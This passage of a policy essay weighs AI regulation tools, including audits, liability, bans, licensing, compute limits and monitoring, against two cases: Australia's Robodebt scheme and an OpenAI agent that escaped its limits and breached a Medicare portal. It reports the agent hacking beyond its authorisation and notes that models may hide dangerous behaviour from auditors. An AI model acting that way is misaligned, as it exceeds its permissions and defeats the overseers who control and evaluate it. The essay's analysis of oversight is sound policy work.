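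Both auditors need a legal right to inspect the systems they audit. British MPs found that independent evaluators of AI models have no guaranteed access, and that companies judge for themselves whether their models are safe enough, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Australia's parliamentary inquiry called for evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside the laboratories, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Access is not enough if nobody acts on the findings. Robodebt went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

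Liability did more for Robodebt's victims, because court cases led the government to refund the money and pay compensation, although years late. It would have cost OpenAI very little, because liability depends on the damage done and this near miss caused little. Criminal law is also hard to apply, because hacking offences usually require intent to break in. Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

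Australia is therefore considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company could be guilty if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the act. The offence would not have helped the student, because no AI developer was involved in averaging her income.

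A well-chosen prohibition might have been her best protection. If the law had forbidden software to cut or reclaim a benefit until an official had checked the facts, someone would have had to look at her payslips. That official would have needed enough time to check them and the authority to overrule the program. A ban on particular uses would do much less about the agent, because OpenAI was using it to study public spending, which nobody would prohibit. The Red Lines call also covers AI behaviours, and a ban on unauthorised hacking would give courts and testers a standard to apply. But developers do not yet know how to make every agent obey such a ban.

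Licensing frontier models, by contrast, could have required OpenAI to prove that it could contain the agent before running it, but would have done nothing about Robodebt. A licence required only for selling the model would not have covered the Medicare case either, because the agent was an unreleased system running inside the company. The British MPs propose a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, which would avoid this gap.

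Limits on computing power or on open models would not have changed either case. OpenAI already had the chips and had not published the model. These limits address other dangers, such as a new developer with poor safeguards, or a criminal who downloads a capable model and removes its protections.

Capacity-building would have helped the student if it had paid for legal advice or for staff to check debts. It would also have helped the agency close the hole in its website. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their sites. The advice is sensible, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because it asks possible victims to pay for part of their protection. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its own records for similar incidents. At that rate, a year's search would cost over $180 million, far more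 than most developing countries could spend looking for intruders.

| Rule | Person wrongly refused a benefit | Agent that escapes its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps only if wrong decisions count as incidents | Speeds up warnings, but does not prevent or detect the escape |
| Independent audits | Can find an unlawful formula or a biased result | Can find dangerous behaviour early, unless the model hides it |
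| Liability | Can bring refunds and compensation, often late | Rewards care, but near misses need penalties as well as damages |
| Prohibited uses | Strong protection if software may not refuse a claim by itself | Weak, because nobody intends the escape |
| Licensing of frontier models | No effect | Potentially strong if it covers training and internal tests |
| Limits on computing power or open weights | No direct effect | Fewer developers and copies to watch, but no restraint on a company that already has the chips |
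| Capacity-building | Better-trained officials and access to advice | Stronger websites and a faster response, but no restraint on the agent |

Reporting, audits, liability and capacity-building can serve both people, but usually only if whoever drafts the rule considers both. Australia's planned standards for frontier AI cover the agent but not the student, who would still have to rely on social security law.

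### Open models and chips

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards. If the model turned out to give good instructions for making a pathogen, the developer could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded. The British MPs list models "whose release cannot be reversed" among the gaps in their country's protection.

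A hospital in Dakar would value the same permanence, because no foreign company could later raise the model's price or cut off access. The hospital could also keep patients' records on its own computers and adapt the model to Wolof. People who favour restrictions answer that the hospital doesn't need the most capable model. Governments could restrict only models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, and let the hospital use those through the developer's service. The hospital could reply that this would leave it dependent on the developer, which it wanted to avoid. Restriction is still defensible for a model that gives real help with weapons of mass destruction, because people in Dakar would be among the victims, but it is much harder to defend for a model that merely competes with an American product.

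Limits on chips raise the same problem for whole countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. A global cap could be just as unequal if it froze existing shares. The United States and China would keep nine-tenths of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers, and all other countries would share the remaining tenth.

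Supporters of a cap can answer that it should apply only to enormous training runs, which no university in Africa could afford. Such a cap would protect the South's present uses of AI but not its ambitions to train models of that size later. A fairer bargain would combine the cap with guaranteed access to computing power. States without nuclear weapons accepted a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire the weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Many developing countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of that bargain, so these countries would want the computing power before they signed an agreement on AI.

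### Monitoring and secrecy

A company can watch its own agents in training without intruding much on anyone's privacy, because machines produced most of the records. But to catch a customer who wants help with a pathogen, it has to scan what people type, and a government may then ask for the results. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" to look for breaches like OpenAI's. If such records include customers' conversations, looking for misbehaving agents also involves searching what people wrote in private.

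Defenders of monitoring can point out that banks already screen payments for money laundering. An AI company could screen only for requests about a few mass-casualty weapons, and hand over a customer's name only when a court orders it. A rights organisation would answer that a filter built to find poison-makers can find strike organisers once somebody changes the list of words, and that courts in some countries will sign any order the police bring. The company could reduce this danger by blocking the request without reporting the customer. A determined terrorist might then try another model, but for most requests this is still the better choice, because students with odd questions about toxins are far more common than terrorists.

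The conflict over secrecy has already arisen in Australia. The government published the 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place", a claim the public cannot check. Two weeks later, at a senator's request, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which showed that OpenAI's warning had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

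Security officials have a good reason to withhold details of a weakness until someone has repaired it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between the detection of a weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, so publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers almost at once. But the portal was already closed, and this risk does not justify hiding how long officials took to read an email.

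Secrecy may also make companies more candid. The Australian inquiry proposes to stop regulators from punishing a company using information it had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might advise it not to look too closely for such activity. Someone harmed by the incident could object that the company gained protection by filing a report she was not allowed to read. A rule could meet both concerns by keeping the report out of penalty proceedings while requiring the company to tell the people affected what had happened.

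Welfare agencies sometimes argue that publishing their methods would help people cheat. Publishing the signs they use to spot fraud can do that, but the argument did not apply to Robodebt, where the important secret was legal advice that the method was unlawful.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas took the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people back the same rule for different reasons, from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He used it to explain how judges with different philosophies can reach the same decision. Stix and Maas propose such agreements only on selected policies that benefit both groups of researchers. The UN has worked this way before. While it was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain observed that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody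 asked them why.

The parties have to agree on what the rule means. If a treaty required companies to report "serious incidents", a rights lawyer might think this covered false welfare debts, while a safety researcher might think it covered AI agents escaping human control. They would discover the disagreement when the first false debt was issued.

Incident reporting is still the best candidate, provided that the text names both kinds of incident. In Australia, its supporters have different reasons for wanting it. OpenAI wants a law because it would set "clear expectations", while Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the government to take more control of an industry that "needs to grow up fast". The cross-party inquiry recommended deadlines for reports. They could all support reporting without agreeing about extinction. It helped that the law would place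 little burden on the companies, and support might shrink if ministries had to report their own mistakes.

Independent audits could also win wide support if the agreement guaranteed access and left the choice of tests to different experts. Capacity-building is easy to agree on but harder to fund. A donor worried about runaway agents and a development ministry trying to keep hospitals running might both fund the same cybersecurity staff. The donor's worry would not give it a reason to fund a welfare adviser.

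Liability could attract rights lawyers, safety researchers and governments that want compensation for their citizens. It would probably lose some of them over how much to protect a company that reports its own failures. Frontier licensing has a narrower appeal because it offers nothing to the student, and a Southern government may fear that its own developers could not afford a licence. That government might accept a licensing scheme that applied only above a very high level of capability and gave its experts a part in the decisions.

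A single list of prohibitions could cover both biometric mass surveillance and AI-made pathogens, as the civil-society coalitions in Geneva proposed. This would partly be a trade, in which the supporters of each ban accept the other ban to get their own. A trade can work, but it gives neither group a reason to defend the other's ban when a government attacks it. The surveillance ban would be dropped first, because many police forces want to keep their cameras.

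This kind of agreement is least likely on limits to open weights and computing power. If a Kenyan official wants to run a capable model on Kenyan computers and a researcher wants nobody to be able to download that model, they disagree about the rule itself. They could negotiate a threshold or a promise of computing power, but each would first have to explain their fears.
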